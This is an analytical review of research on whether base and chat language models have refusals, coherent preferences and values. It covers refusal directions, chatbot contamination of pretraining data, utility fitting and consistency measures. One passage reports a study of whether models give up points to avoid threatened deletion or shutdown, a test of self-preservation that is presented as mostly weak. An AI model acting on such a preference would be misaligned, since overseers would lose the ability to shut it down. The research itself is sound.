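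Reblitz-Richardson compares the 0.155 with 0.999 for moral content, but the 0.999 comes from comparing the base model with its own earlier checkpoints. The fairer comparison is with 0.757, the similarity between moral directions before and after supervised fine-tuning, and the gap is still large. Some of it may come from formatting, since the chat model's refusal decision is located at a chat-template token that would have had little meaning for the base model.

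These results are compatible if fine-tuning builds a mostly new refusal mechanism that overlaps slightly with an old one. With a cosine of 0.155, adding a vector of length 10 along the chat direction also moves the activations 1.55 along the base direction. Kissane's team could tune the size of the added vector, so even a small overlap might have been enough to produce refusals. The base direction captures little of the chat model's refusal mechanism, so it transfers poorly to that model.

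### What recent base models have read

Lawrence Chan and other readers of the post by Kissane and colleagues objected that Qwen and Gemma might not be base models in the usual sense. They quoted the technical report for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, which says its developers used earlier Qwen models to synthesise pretraining data and included "high-quality multi-task instruction data". Nobody outside Alibaba knows whether Qwen 1.5 was trained this way too, but that would explain why its base model handled a chat template easily. The Gemma 2 report says Google filtered its pretraining data to remove "unwanted or unsafe utterances". Kissane and colleagues accepted the point and added it to their limitations.

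Contamination can therefore take three forms: chatbot transcripts that people have posted online, instruction data that developers include on purpose, and safety filtering. The first two give the model refusals to imitate. Filtering adds no refusals, but it can change what usually follows a harmful request. If 90 of 100 harmful requests in the raw data receive an answer and 10 receive a refusal, a filter that deletes 80 of the answers leaves 10 of each. A model that accurately predicts the filtered data will then refuse half the time instead of a tenth of the time.

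Two experiments with new models confirm that pretraining can teach refusal-like behaviour. For *Safety Pretraining* (2025), researchers rewrote harmful web pages as dialogues in which an assistant politely declines a request and gives reasons. They also replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations so that the behaviour would not depend on those two words. For *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), researchers added passages of safety reflection to pretraining data. Before any fine-tuning, one set of jailbreaks succeeded 9.89% of the time against an ordinary base model, and 2.92% and 1.01% of the time against base models trained with two versions of the reflections.

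Even developers who do nothing like this now have trouble avoiding chatbot text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about one in four web pages open to crawlers contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with few before late 2022. Some developers also deliberately add chatbot text for reasons unrelated to safety. Near the end of pretraining, for example, the developers of Olmo 3 included long worked solutions written by other companies' reasoning models.

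The same doubt applies to any assistant-like trait in a recent base model, such as a consistent preference for helpful outcomes. Researchers need a model whose training data either predate chatbots or can be searched before they attribute such a trait to human writing.

### Models with little or no chatbot text

Meta collected the web data for LLaMA 1, the older model in the original experiment, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the model's other sources, such as books and code, are unlikely to contain ChatGPT's refusals. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues also credit earlier work that found refusals in the base version of Llama 2 7B, whose data end in September 2022.

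LLaMA 1's refusals, however, were short and blunt, while Vicuna wrote long, moralising explanations. When the researchers steered LLaMA 1 with its own refusal direction, it often claimed that it didn't understand the request or couldn't do it. They call these "incompetent refusals". LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model that sometimes repeated the instruction, so the difference in manner might be due to its lower ability as well as the absence of chatbot text in its training data.

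Some of the base model's "refusals" may have been confused responses that began with "I cannot". Confusion alone should have produced similar responses to harmless requests, but it rarely did. However, the harmful requests may also have been harder or stranger than the harmless ones, so harmless requests on equally unusual subjects would have been a better control.

Pythia 12B provides cleaner evidence because its training data, a collection called the Pile, are public. A reader of the post searched the Pile for a refusal like the one Pythia had written and found none. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted how often a typical chatbot phrase, "as an AI language model", occurs in several sets of training data, and found no occurrences in the Pile. In Dolma, a newer collection that approximates the pretraining data of OLMo 2, the phrase occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens, or about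 730 times in 2.6 trillion tokens. In the much smaller set of dialogues used for OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning, it occurs about 2,700 times per billion tokens.

A model can learn to refuse without that phrase, so these counts don't measure refusals in general. They do make it unlikely that Pythia's 13% came from imitating chatbots. People often refuse things in fiction, customer service and forum arguments, and a model can presumably combine these examples into a refusal that nobody wrote.

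Šekrst also examined how OLMo 2 1B uses text about AI from its training data. In about 40,000 continuations from the base model's checkpoints, 765 contained a first-person description of the speaker as an AI, and 74% of those came from prompts that began a story about a chatbot. When the prompt simply asked a question, under 1% of continuations contained such a description. Šekrst had expected these descriptions to become more common as the model trained on more of Dolma, but they levelled off after an early rise. The base model had learned how chatbots talk, but it mostly produced such text when the context contained a chatbot.

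Contamination may therefore have less effect than feared when a prompt doesn't suggest a chatbot, but refusal experiments on base models nearly always use prompts that do.

### Three explanations for the same refusal

A base model might refuse because its training data contains chatbot refusals, because it predicts that the speaker it is simulating would refuse, or because it has a disposition against harm. The first two explanations overlap, since a model that imitates chatbot refusals is also predicting a speaker. They differ on whether the model could have learned to refuse from ordinary human writing alone. A disposition against harm would have to appear regardless of which speaker the model was simulating.

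| Test | Contamination | Prediction of a speaker | Disposition against harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on data without chatbot text or filtering | No refusals | Some refusals, in the manner of human writers | Some refusals |
| Retraining after deleting chatbot refusals | Refusals nearly disappear | Refusals become rarer or change in style | Little change |
| Renaming the assistant as someone unscrupulous | Refusals become rarer | Refusals become rarer | Little change |
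| Harmful text with no request and no assistant | No objection to continuing it | Continues it as the context warrants | Gives it less probability than the context warrants |

LLaMA 1 and Pythia are evidence that contamination does not fully explain refusals in base models. It is still a good explanation for the polished, chatbot-like refusals of Qwen and Gemma, because training on many chatbot transcripts would likely produce refusals in that style.

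To tell whether a base model refuses because of its own disposition or because it predicts that the speaker would refuse, one has to change the speaker. A commenter on the post suggested that a base model would predict a "henchman" to be much less scrupulous than an "assistant". If a base model helps with a request when writing as a henchman but declines it when writing as an assistant, the refusal comes from its prediction of how the assistant would behave. This is the result one would expect under the selection view. Pythia's jump from 13% to 100% shows how strongly a description of the speaker can affect refusals, though both of its prompts described an assistant.

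In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) gave the Olmo-3-7B base model 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that sounded similar, such as how to stop a Python process, and supplied different opening words for its replies. When they started the reply with "I'm sorry", the model went on to refuse both kinds of request, though the automatic classifier also read the supplied words, which may have influenced its classifications. One opening that contained "Okay" led to harmful content in 42.4% of responses to unsafe requests. Another that differed only in punctuation and spacing reduced this to 0.2% and made the model refuse selectively, much as the chat version does.

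The selective opening resembles the start of the synthetic reasoning in Olmo 3's training data, where 83% of the worked solutions begin with "Okay". Fine-tuned models wrote those solutions, so the base model may have learned from them to assess a request before answering. Wang and colleagues also compared the model's activations with those from training documents. After "I'm sorry", the model's activations moved closer to those from documents with paragraphs that open like refusals. Such documents occur in both the early and late parts of the training data.

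A disposition against harm is weak if a change of punctuation can remove it. Chat models may be fragile in the same way. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a response, and that some jailbreaks exploit this. Since people readily say that chat models are disposed to refuse, it would be inconsistent to deny this of base models because of fragility alone. But chat models refuse reliably under ordinary conditions, without anyone choosing their first words, and the base models in these experiments did not.

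Editing the training data would test contamination most directly. Wang and colleagues did this for reasoning by replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout the late part of Olmo 3's pretraining data and retraining the model. When they started replies with "Chicken", the retrained model solved 37.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a model trained on the unedited data solved 2.4%. Researchers could test refusals the same way, by deleting chatbot-written refusals from the data, retraining the model, and measuring how many harmful requests it still declines.

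With open training data, researchers could also count how often people in the remaining text refuse comparable requests, to check whether the model refuses more often than accurate prediction requires.

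## Whether preferences become more coherent with scale

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models rank outcomes more coherently, and concluded that value systems emerge with scale. This is the best-known evidence that language models have values nobody deliberately trained into them. But every model they list is a chat model, so they have not shown that the trend holds for base models. Chat models refuse harmful requests far more reliably than base models do, and they might also have more consistent preferences.

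### From choices to utilities

The experiment uses 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid that devastates the Earth. The researchers required each model to choose one outcome from a pair, asked every question ten times with the outcomes in each order, and recorded how often the model picked each one.

The researchers asked about 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, collecting about 179,000 answers per model. After each round of questions, they estimated the utilities, then asked mostly about pairs whose outcomes had similar estimates and few comparisons so far.

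They then fitted a Thurstonian utility model, which treats each outcome's utility as a draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². The predicted chance that the language model picks x over y is the chance that x's draw is the higher of the two:

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in GELU. If x has a mean of 1.0, y has a mean of 0.2, and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 0.8 and the predicted rate is 79%. With variances of 0.125, the same gap between the means would give 95%.

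The fit estimates 1,000 numbers, two for each outcome. To measure coherence, the researchers held back a random set of pairs and checked how accurately the fitted utilities predicted which outcome in each pair the model picked more often. GPT-4o scored 92.0%, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that chose at random.

They also measured confidence, the share of a pair's 20 answers that went to the more popular outcome. GPT-4o averaged 90.3%. The coin-flipper averaged 58.7%, which is above 50% because 20 coin flips rarely split evenly.

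The comparison with a coin-flipper rules out random choice, but a model that only predicted what most people would say could also score well.

### What changes with scale

Mazeika and colleagues applied the method to 18 open and 5 proprietary models. They used accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, as their measure of scale. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of high-scoring models better than those of low-scoring ones, and high-scoring models were also more confident.

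Preference cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, became rarer as models got larger, and their rate fell below 1% in the largest models. Random choices would produce a cycle 25% of the time. Three outcomes form three pairs, and random choices on those pairs can come out in eight equally likely ways, two of which are cycles.

Choices could become more consistent with scale even if small and large models have the same ranking, because larger models may make fewer mistakes when they report it. Suppose a model has a perfectly consistent ranking but gives the wrong answer with probability e, independently for each pair. Its pairwise choices among three outcomes then form a cycle with probability e(1 − e), which is 25% if e is 50%, 9% if e is 10%, and about 1% if e is 1%.

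The choice of MMLU makes this hard to rule out, because it also asks for a letter as the answer, so a model that handles lettered questions badly will tend to do badly on both tests. Mazeika and colleagues showed that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini give much the same utilities in seven languages, with different option labels, and when the questions appear in the middle of long software logs. That is good evidence of stability in two capable models, but it doesn't show what goes wrong in the weak ones.

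The researchers also looked for utilities inside three Llama chat models. They trained linear probes to predict each outcome's fitted mean and variance from a model's activations, then checked how well these predictions accounted for the model's choices. Accuracy was near chance for the 1-billion-parameter model and rose with size, approaching the accuracy of the directly fitted utilities. However, the probes' targets are fitted to the model's answers. If a small model answers almost at random, no probe can predict its answers, even if its activations clearly distinguish good outcomes from bad ones.

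The researchers also tested whether the utilities fit together the way decision theory requires. A lottery's utility should equal the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. They tried explicit lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and implicit ones, such as an election victory by a party with several possible candidates. They also checked whether models value the means to an end they value. In one scenario, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't, so a model that values the promotion should also value the hard work.

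| Measure | Correlation with MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the fitted utilities on held-back pairs | 0.76 |
| Error in valuing explicit lotteries | −0.87 |
| Error in valuing implicit lotteries | −0.68 |
| Error in valuing means to an end | −0.56 |
| Spread of utilities among models with similar MMLU scores | −0.98 |
| Acceptance of future changes to the model's preferences | −0.64 |

When the researchers made the probabilities in the means-to-an-end scenarios unrealistic, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the errors were much larger and hardly varied with MMLU accuracy. The models were evidently relying on information about careers and employers. This is a sign of structure, because random or purely word-by-word ratings would not depend on whether a scenario was realistic. A good predictor of human judgements would also show this pattern, since people value hard work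 partly for its usual results.

### Which stage of training the trend reflects

Mazeika and colleagues used fine-tuned models, although some of the plots label them with names that look like those of base models, such as "Llama 3.2 1B" and "Qwen2.5 0.5B". In the model list of the version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, all the open models are "Chat", "Instruct" or "it" (instruction-tuned) releases, and the proprietary ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are chat models too. The later version adds the coin-flip baseline but no base models.

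Comparing small and large models within a family might still tell us something about pretraining. Developers usually fine-tune these models in similar ways, so if the large ones have more coherent preferences, the difference might come from what they learned in pretraining. But it could also come from fine-tuning, because a larger network learns more from the same data. The comparison across families is even harder to interpret because it spans models from the Llama 2 chat models of 2023 to GPT-4o, and both pretraining and fine-tuning changed a great deal in between.

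Fine-tuning can change a model's utilities. The researchers simulated a citizens' assembly with profiles drawn from US census data and used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match its votes. After two passes through 10,196 questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. If such short training can do this, the developer's own fine-tuning could also have shaped the original ranking.

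The strongest hint that preferences originate in pretraining is the similarity between the utilities of more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues hypothesise that shared pretraining data causes this similarity, but they did not test it. Similar fine-tuning might also be the cause, and two other explanations require no change in values.

Measurement error can make large models appear to agree more than small ones, even when their true agreement is the same. Noise multiplies the true correlation between two sets of scores by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. If two small models have a true correlation of 0.9 but each has a reliability of only 0.5, their measured correlation will be 0.45. For two large models with the same true correlation and reliabilities of 0.95, it will be about 0.86.

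The other possible explanation is shared knowledge. The questions ask about observations of the world, and each model compares them with what it already believes. The researchers point out that a model that believes cancer has been cured may give little utility to news of a cure. They saw little sign of such distortion in practice, but more capable models know more of the same facts, and this alone would bring their answers closer together.

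The same model can also produce very different rankings depending on the persona it adopts, as the assistant-character reading would predict. The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump.

### Choosing A whatever it says

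When shown the same two outcomes in both orders, models sometimes pick the same letter each time, which means they pick different outcomes. GPT-4o did this when offered $3,000 or a car, always answering "A". With $10,000 or $1,000 in place of the $3,000, its answer depended on the outcomes. In uncertain cases, GPT-4o tended towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B".

When a model always answers "A", whichever option is listed first, Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, expressed by a model that has to pick a letter. A critic could instead say that a model whose choice depends on an option's position doesn't have a preference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, and across many models this made the fitted utilities noticeably better at predicting held-out choices.

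The improvement is weaker evidence than they suggest, because averaging removes a bias towards one letter whatever caused it. The example of the car is more informative, since the letter decided only when the sums were close. Even so, the model needs no special strategy for expressing indifference. If it picks A whenever

u(A) − u(B) + b > 0

where u is utility and b is a fixed bias towards the letter A, it will answer "A" in both orders whenever the two utilities differ by less than b. With a bias of 0.5, a utility gap of 0.3 produces "always A", though the model does favour one outcome slightly.

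So order effects don't show that a model lacks preferences, and averaging over both orders is reasonable. But they make the trend with scale harder to interpret. A small model with a large order bias would look indifferent between two outcomes even if its utilities for them clearly differed. Mazeika and colleagues report that order effects become rarer in larger models and treat the resulting increase in confidence as a sign that preferences are becoming more complete, but a shrinking bias alone would produce the same increase.

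### Testing the ranking on new outcomes

A good fit can also suggest more precision than the model's choices support. To compare the value of lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N people in each country, then looked for the numbers of people that had equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If two countries' curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. With a slope of 0.5, a difference of 1.15 gives a rate of about ten to one. Modest differences in utility, or modest errors in estimating them, can therefore change the exchange rate greatly.

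Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, raise a more general objection, which philosophers often make, that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices doesn't show whether the chooser has values that extend to new cases. The coin-flip baseline partly answers this, since random choices fail the test on held-back pairs. But the held-back pairs involve the same 500 outcomes as the fitted pairs, so the test doesn't show what happens when the outcomes change.

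If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. To test this, Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from Mazeika's set and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. In an example on the project's web page for *Incoherent Values?*, the original outcome, "A human is happy for ten minutes", is step 4. Step 1 is a faint flicker of contentment, and step 7 is a happiness more intense than anything the person has ever felt.

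GPT-5.5 then checked the ladders, for instance by putting each shuffled set of seven back in order, and 100 of 146 ladders passed. The researchers compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes, asking 20 times per pair. For each ladder and each comparison outcome this gives seven win rates, p₁ to p₇, and the series passes the test of strict monotonicity if the rates never fall:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

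GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a chat model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did not consistently choose greater happiness more often than lesser happiness when the alternative was saving one alligator from death. It chose "A human is happy for ten minutes" less often than a mild, low-key happiness, and it chose the greatest happiness less often than the second greatest.

When chat models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they ordered them correctly 97.3% of the time on average. But only about 63% of their series passed the monotonicity test, averaged over 15 configurations, so their choices involving a third outcome were often inconsistent with the order they gave in direct comparisons.

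Larger models did not consistently do better on the test. When the models answered without first writing out their reasoning, GPT-5.4 Nano passed 25.3% of the time, GPT-5.4 Mini 54.1%, and standard GPT-5.4, the largest of the three, 41.3%. With reasoning, the figures were 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Mini beat the standard model in both conditions, and Nano with reasoning beat the standard model without it. Ministral 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, two much smaller models, scored about 60% without reasoning.

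Reasoning helped five of the six models that the researchers tested with and without it, but GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score dropped from 79.5% to 70.7%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, might make the small model more coherent, but they acknowledge that it also makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Three sizes of GPT-5.4 are too few to refute a trend across 23 models, especially since the two studies measure different kinds of coherence.

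Strict monotonicity is also an odd measure. A series of win rates that dips from 0.50 to 0.48 fails, even though it contains no cycle of majority preferences. A high score can mean either that a model responds to improvements consistently or that it barely responds to them. For example, a model passes if its win rate is 1 at every step, even though it has ignored the differences between the steps. The two configurations of Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first and third, apparently partly because their win rates hardly changed from one step to the next.

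Ajayi and colleagues also found that monotonicity varied by subject. Without reasoning, models averaged 68% on life and species but only 40% on religion and 38% on personal freedom, where people disagree more. The researchers suggest that the models may be faithfully reproducing contradictions in their training data. This would support the idea that the models predict text by many authors. The evidence is limited, though, because the test has only four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion.

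### The base model in the ladder test

The test includes one base model, GLM-4.5 Base, which scored far lower than any chat model on strict monotonicity. The pattern differed on the other measures.

| Model | Kind | Accuracy within ladders | Strict monotonicity | Isotonic R² | Significant trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | Chat | 98.2% | 80.1% | 0.955 | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid, no reasoning | Chat | 98.6% | 79.5% | 0.957 | 79.1% |
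| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | Chat | 99.0% | 41.3% | 0.880 | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, no reasoning | Chat | 95.8% | 25.3% | 0.853 | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Base | Base | Not reported | 10.1% | 0.964 | 87.4% |

Isotonic R² measures how closely a series of win rates follows the best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls, with 1 as a perfect fit. The last column gives the share of series with a statistically significant upward trend on the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which uses the individual answers. GLM-4.5 Base did better than most chat models on both measures. Knowing the step also helped predict its choices on 99% of the ladders, the highest share for any model.

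According to the paper's appendix, the base model's trend is strong but in the wrong direction. Isotonic R² cannot show this because it does not distinguish falling curves from rising ones. But the trend test counts only rising curves, and it was significant in 87.4% of the base model's series, so the appendix's description is hard to reconcile with the table.

Small dips in a mostly rising curve would explain the numbers better. The researchers scored the base model by the probabilities it assigned to the answers, whereas the chat models wrote their answers at a temperature of 0, which makes a model give its most likely answer almost every time. A chat model's win rates should therefore often be exactly 0, 0.5 or 1, which would produce many ties, and ties pass the test. If the base model's win rates fell between these values, ties would be rare, and a small dip could cause a failure. For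 example, the series 0.40, 0.44, 0.43, 0.47, 0.50, 0.53, 0.56 fails because of a single drop of 0.01, even though its isotonic R² is above 0.99. Seven different numbers in random order would pass once in 5,040 times, so a pass rate of 10.1% could be far above chance.

The gap between GLM-4.5 Base (10.1%) and GLM-4.5 Hybrid (79.5%) may therefore be due as much to the scoring as to fine-tuning. A fair comparison would score both models by their probabilities and count only dips too large to be noise. It would also need the base model's accuracy within ladders, which the researchers did not measure because they lacked the hardware. Without it, it is unclear whether the base model's ordering of the steps is inconsistent or is consistent but different from the intended one.

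On its project page, *Incoherent Values?* calls the low score "strong support" for the view that base models are superpositions of many personas, from which post-training selects. But a superposition alone doesn't predict a low score. If every persona is more likely to choose an outcome each time it improves, and the proportions of personas stay fixed, the mixture's probability of choosing that outcome will also rise at every step. The probability can fall only if some personas dislike the improvement or the wording of a step changes which personas are likely to be speaking.

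The wording could well have that effect, since a sentence about an "irrepressible smile", from step 7 of the happiness ladder, may suggest a different sort of writer than a plain statement that someone is happy. But ordinary noise would also cause dips, and dips would also appear if the model had never learned to answer lettered questions. The 10.1% is consistent with both the selection view and the imposition view, which holds that the base model has no steady ranking until fine-tuning supplies one.

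### Whether stated preferences affect behaviour

A coherent ranking matters more if it affects what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a given museum the model would save from a fire, and measured how often the answer was the option with the highest utility. This "utility maximization" score correlated with MMLU accuracy at 0.87 and exceeded 60% for the largest models. The result shows that the preferences don't depend entirely on the answer labels A and B. But the model only names a painting, and its answer has no consequences for it.

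In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested whether models would give up points to avoid a penalty or gain a reward. They told each model to score as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3, which earned that many points. Choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as deletion, shutdown or reduced computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, choosing 2 brought free time. The researchers ran each version 50 times at each level of severity or reward, on chat models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families.

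Of 48 combinations of model and scenario, 23 showed a statistically significant relation between the level and the choice, but the researchers judged only 5 (10.4%) to show meaningfully coherent preferences. The paper's introduction gives this share as 8.3%. They found no trade-off in 26 combinations. They conclude that current systems lack unified preference structures.

That conclusion goes further than the game's results support. A model that always picks 3 may be following the instruction to maximise points or treating the threat as fictional, and either would be consistent. The experiment does suggest that any preference these models have about their own deletion is usually too weak or too dependent on context to override a simple instruction.

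In 2026 researchers tested more directly whether preferences affect effort, using seven recent chat models. They first used forced choices to find how each model ranked outcomes. The rankings were again coherent and included some unwelcome preferences, such as valuing people from sub-Saharan Africa far above Western Europeans. The researchers then asked the models for persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompts described a competition in which good work would bring about an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking.

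Three other language models judged the results, and the researchers counted only unanimous verdicts. None of the seven models wrote reliably better on any of the four tasks when the outcome was one it ranked highly. Their writing also did not improve when the difference in utility between the two outcomes was larger. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not improve the work compared with a competition that had no stated outcome.

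The models could write better, because telling them to make their best effort improved the writing in all four tasks. They also seem to have recognised the stakes, since the models that didn't refuse wrote somewhat worse when success would fund something plainly harmful, such as an ethnically targeted bioweapon. The researchers conclude that forced choices don't identify desires that motivate a model's behaviour, and that the strange rankings are therefore probably not a safety concern.

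The result is a serious problem for anyone who treats fitted utilities as goals, but it is less decisive about preferences in a looser sense. Developers train chat models to write well on any subject. A conscientious translator might also work equally well for a charity she loves and a company she finds dull, but still care which one succeeds. Her preference would show in which job she accepted. The experiment did not let the models choose between tasks, so their preferences might still affect what an AI agent does when it can decide what to work on.

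Calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also improved the essays and grant abstracts. The description of the writer therefore affected the quality of the work, but the model's own stated preferences did not. This would make sense if the model is predicting how a given character would write. In that case, base models should show the same pattern, though the experiment did not test them. Base models also pose a further difficulty, because they have no fixed character whose preferences could be used as an incentive.

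## Preferences measured in base models themselves

A base model given the prompt "Which do you prefer? A) a kayak B) a bicycle. Answer:" predicts how a document containing that text would continue. The document might be a survey, a personality test or a quiz with an answer key. The letter the model gives the highest probability depends on the kind of document and on how often "A" is the answer in such documents. It may also depend on something like a preference between kayaks and bicycles, but a single answer isn't enough to distinguish that from the other influences.

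### Lettered questions and unfinished sentences

Researchers can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly, so the base model doesn't have to write a usable answer. Probabilities also make it possible to separate the pull of a letter from the pull of the option behind it. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.8 when the kayak is option A, and 0.6 when the bicycle is option A. Anyone who recorded only the likelier letter would see "A" both times and might call the model indifferent. The log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], are 1.39 and 0.41. If the effects of letter and content add up on this scale, then

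content = (1.39 − 0.41) / 2 = 0.49

letter = (1.39 + 0.41) / 2 = 0.90

Without the effect of the option's letter, the model leans towards the kayak by about 62% to 38%, but the letter influenced the choice nearly twice as much as the kayak did. This assumes that the two effects add, which one could check by relabelling the options 1 and 2.

The alternative is to drop the letters and measure how the model finishes a sentence about a favourite. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* did this with base models from the Pythia and OLMo families, many of which had only 160 million parameters. It tested whether a preference could pass from one model to another, not which preferences the models already had. One base model, fine-tuned to favour a particular animal, wrote sequences of numbers, and a second base model was trained on them. A control model was trained on numbers written by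 a base model that had not been fine-tuned.

When both models started as copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of the runs gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among those runs was 35 percentage points. The effect was much stronger on prompts about favourites than on unrelated ones, such as arithmetic. So this method can detect a preference in a very small base model.

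It is less clear whose preference the method detects. In some experiments, the researchers trained a base model on synthetic documents that presented an animal as people's favorite. A model trained on documents about bears then scored as preferring bears, although the documents described only people's preferences. A "preference" for dogs that a base model shows without this training could also come from text about what people love.

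The score also misses part of what the model has learned. Putting the statements of preference at the start of each document instead of the end left the trained model's score about the same, but the model passed on much less of the preference. Writing the statements in the first person raised the score but also reduced how much of the preference the model passed on.

These experiments compare one animal's probability across two models. Ranking several animals within one unmodified base model is harder, because common words are already more probable. Suppose "dog" has a probability of 0.01 in neutral text and 0.05 after an opening about favourites, while "axolotl" goes from 0.00001 to 0.002. The increase for "dog" is about 20 times as large, but "axolotl" has become 200 times as likely and "dog" only 5 times. The favourite therefore depends on whether we subtract the probabilities or divide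 them, and we can't tell from the model which calculation is right.

Longer descriptions of outcomes make this worse, because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token in a ten-token description has a probability of 0.2, the whole description has a probability of about one in ten million, however desirable the outcome. Dividing the log probability by length helps, but it favors stock phrases over unusual ones. This is a good reason to keep labeling outcomes such as a fall in global poverty with letters, even with base models.

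### Which kind of model answers more consistently

The largest direct comparison of base and chat models here uses questions with lettered answers. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested the base versions of Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and Yi 34B (from the Chinese company 01.AI), alongside chat models built from them. GPT-4 wrote the questions, which cover more than 300 topics in four languages, counting translations. Each topic usually has four or five yes-or-no questions, each with several paraphrases. Under "euthanasia", one question asks whether it is morally acceptable and another whether it should be legal.

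The base models needed a worked example to answer in the right format. Moore and colleagues used "Is this a question?", with the options "yes" and "no" and the answer "yes". They then put the options in random order, read the probability of each option letter, and converted these probabilities into probabilities that the model supports or opposes the topic.

A model is consistent, on their definition, if these probabilities stay much the same from one question to the next. To measure this, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their midpoint M:

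JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

For each topic, they found the central distribution that lies closest to all of the model's answers, then averaged the distances from it. A score of 0 means that every answer was identical. The maximum is about 0.46, for a model that fully supports the topic in half of its answers and fully opposes it in the other half. (This maximum matches the square root of the formula above, so the worked examples below use the root.)

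On U.S. topics in English, the base version of Llama 3 was more consistent than the chat version, and both were more consistent than people.

| Who answered | Kind | Average inconsistency | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | Chat | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 84 people | – | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

The other base models also had lower topic inconsistency than their chat versions. Base models were generally more consistent across paraphrases too. Llama 3 appears to be an exception, but Moore and colleagues describe its result in two ways that are hard to reconcile.

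This is surprising on the imposition view, because if fine-tuning supplied steady values, chat models should be more consistent than base models.

### Being consistent without having a view

However, the measure gives a perfect score to a model that answers every question with 50% support and 50% opposition, and it is lenient towards models that come close to this. A model whose probability of support is two thirds on half of the questions and one third on the other half favours each stance equally often, but its inconsistency is only 0.12, the same as the average for the Llama 3 base model. A model that fully supports the topic on four questions out of five and fully opposes it on the fifth has more than twice that inconsistency, although most people would say it had the clearer view.

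A base model could get the lower score even if the questions had no effect on its answers. If it always put two thirds of its probability on "A", the random order of the options would turn this into two thirds support on some questions and one third on others. It would also be about equally consistent on every topic, as Moore and colleagues found for base models. The questions must have affected the Llama 3 base model's answers to some extent, because it scored about 0.2 on euthanasia and 0.1 on women's rights. But its scores ranged only from 0.07 to 0.20, which fits mild responses across all topics better than firm views on some.

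Moore and colleagues had a good reason to use probabilities, because counting only the favoured answers would hide the difference in consistency between a person who is always undecided about euthanasia and one who switches between certain support and certain opposition. They treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for having a value, so their result is compatible with base models having no views on these topics, a possibility they did not test.

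Their comparison with people hints at how much this matters. People could answer only yes or no, so they could not hedge. When the researchers switched to entropy calculated from the favoured answers alone, the gap between people and models shrank. The same calculation for each base model and its chat version would show how much of that gap comes from hedging. It would also help to report how far each model's probabilities lie from 50%, after separating the effect of an answer's letter from that of its content.

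On women's rights the ranking was reversed. The Llama 3 chat model scored 0, meaning perfect consistency, while the base model scored about 0.1. If fine-tuning makes a model more decisive, it will lower the score where the model's answers all point the same way and raise it where they don't, even if no answer changes direction.

### Saying yes to everything

The wording of the questions is another problem, and it affects the chat models most. Moore and colleagues kept four questions on women's rights, and "yes" expresses support in all of them. On euthanasia, "yes" expresses support in three questions and opposition in the other two, which ask whether legalisation could lead to a slippery slope or to misuse. A model that always said "yes" would therefore score 0 on women's rights and roughly 0.45 on euthanasia, and the Llama 3 chat model scored 0 and about 0.4.

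Someone can answer "yes" to all five questions on euthanasia without contradiction. Many people want it to be legal and also worry that someone might abuse the law, so part of what the measure counts as inconsistency is mixed but coherent views.

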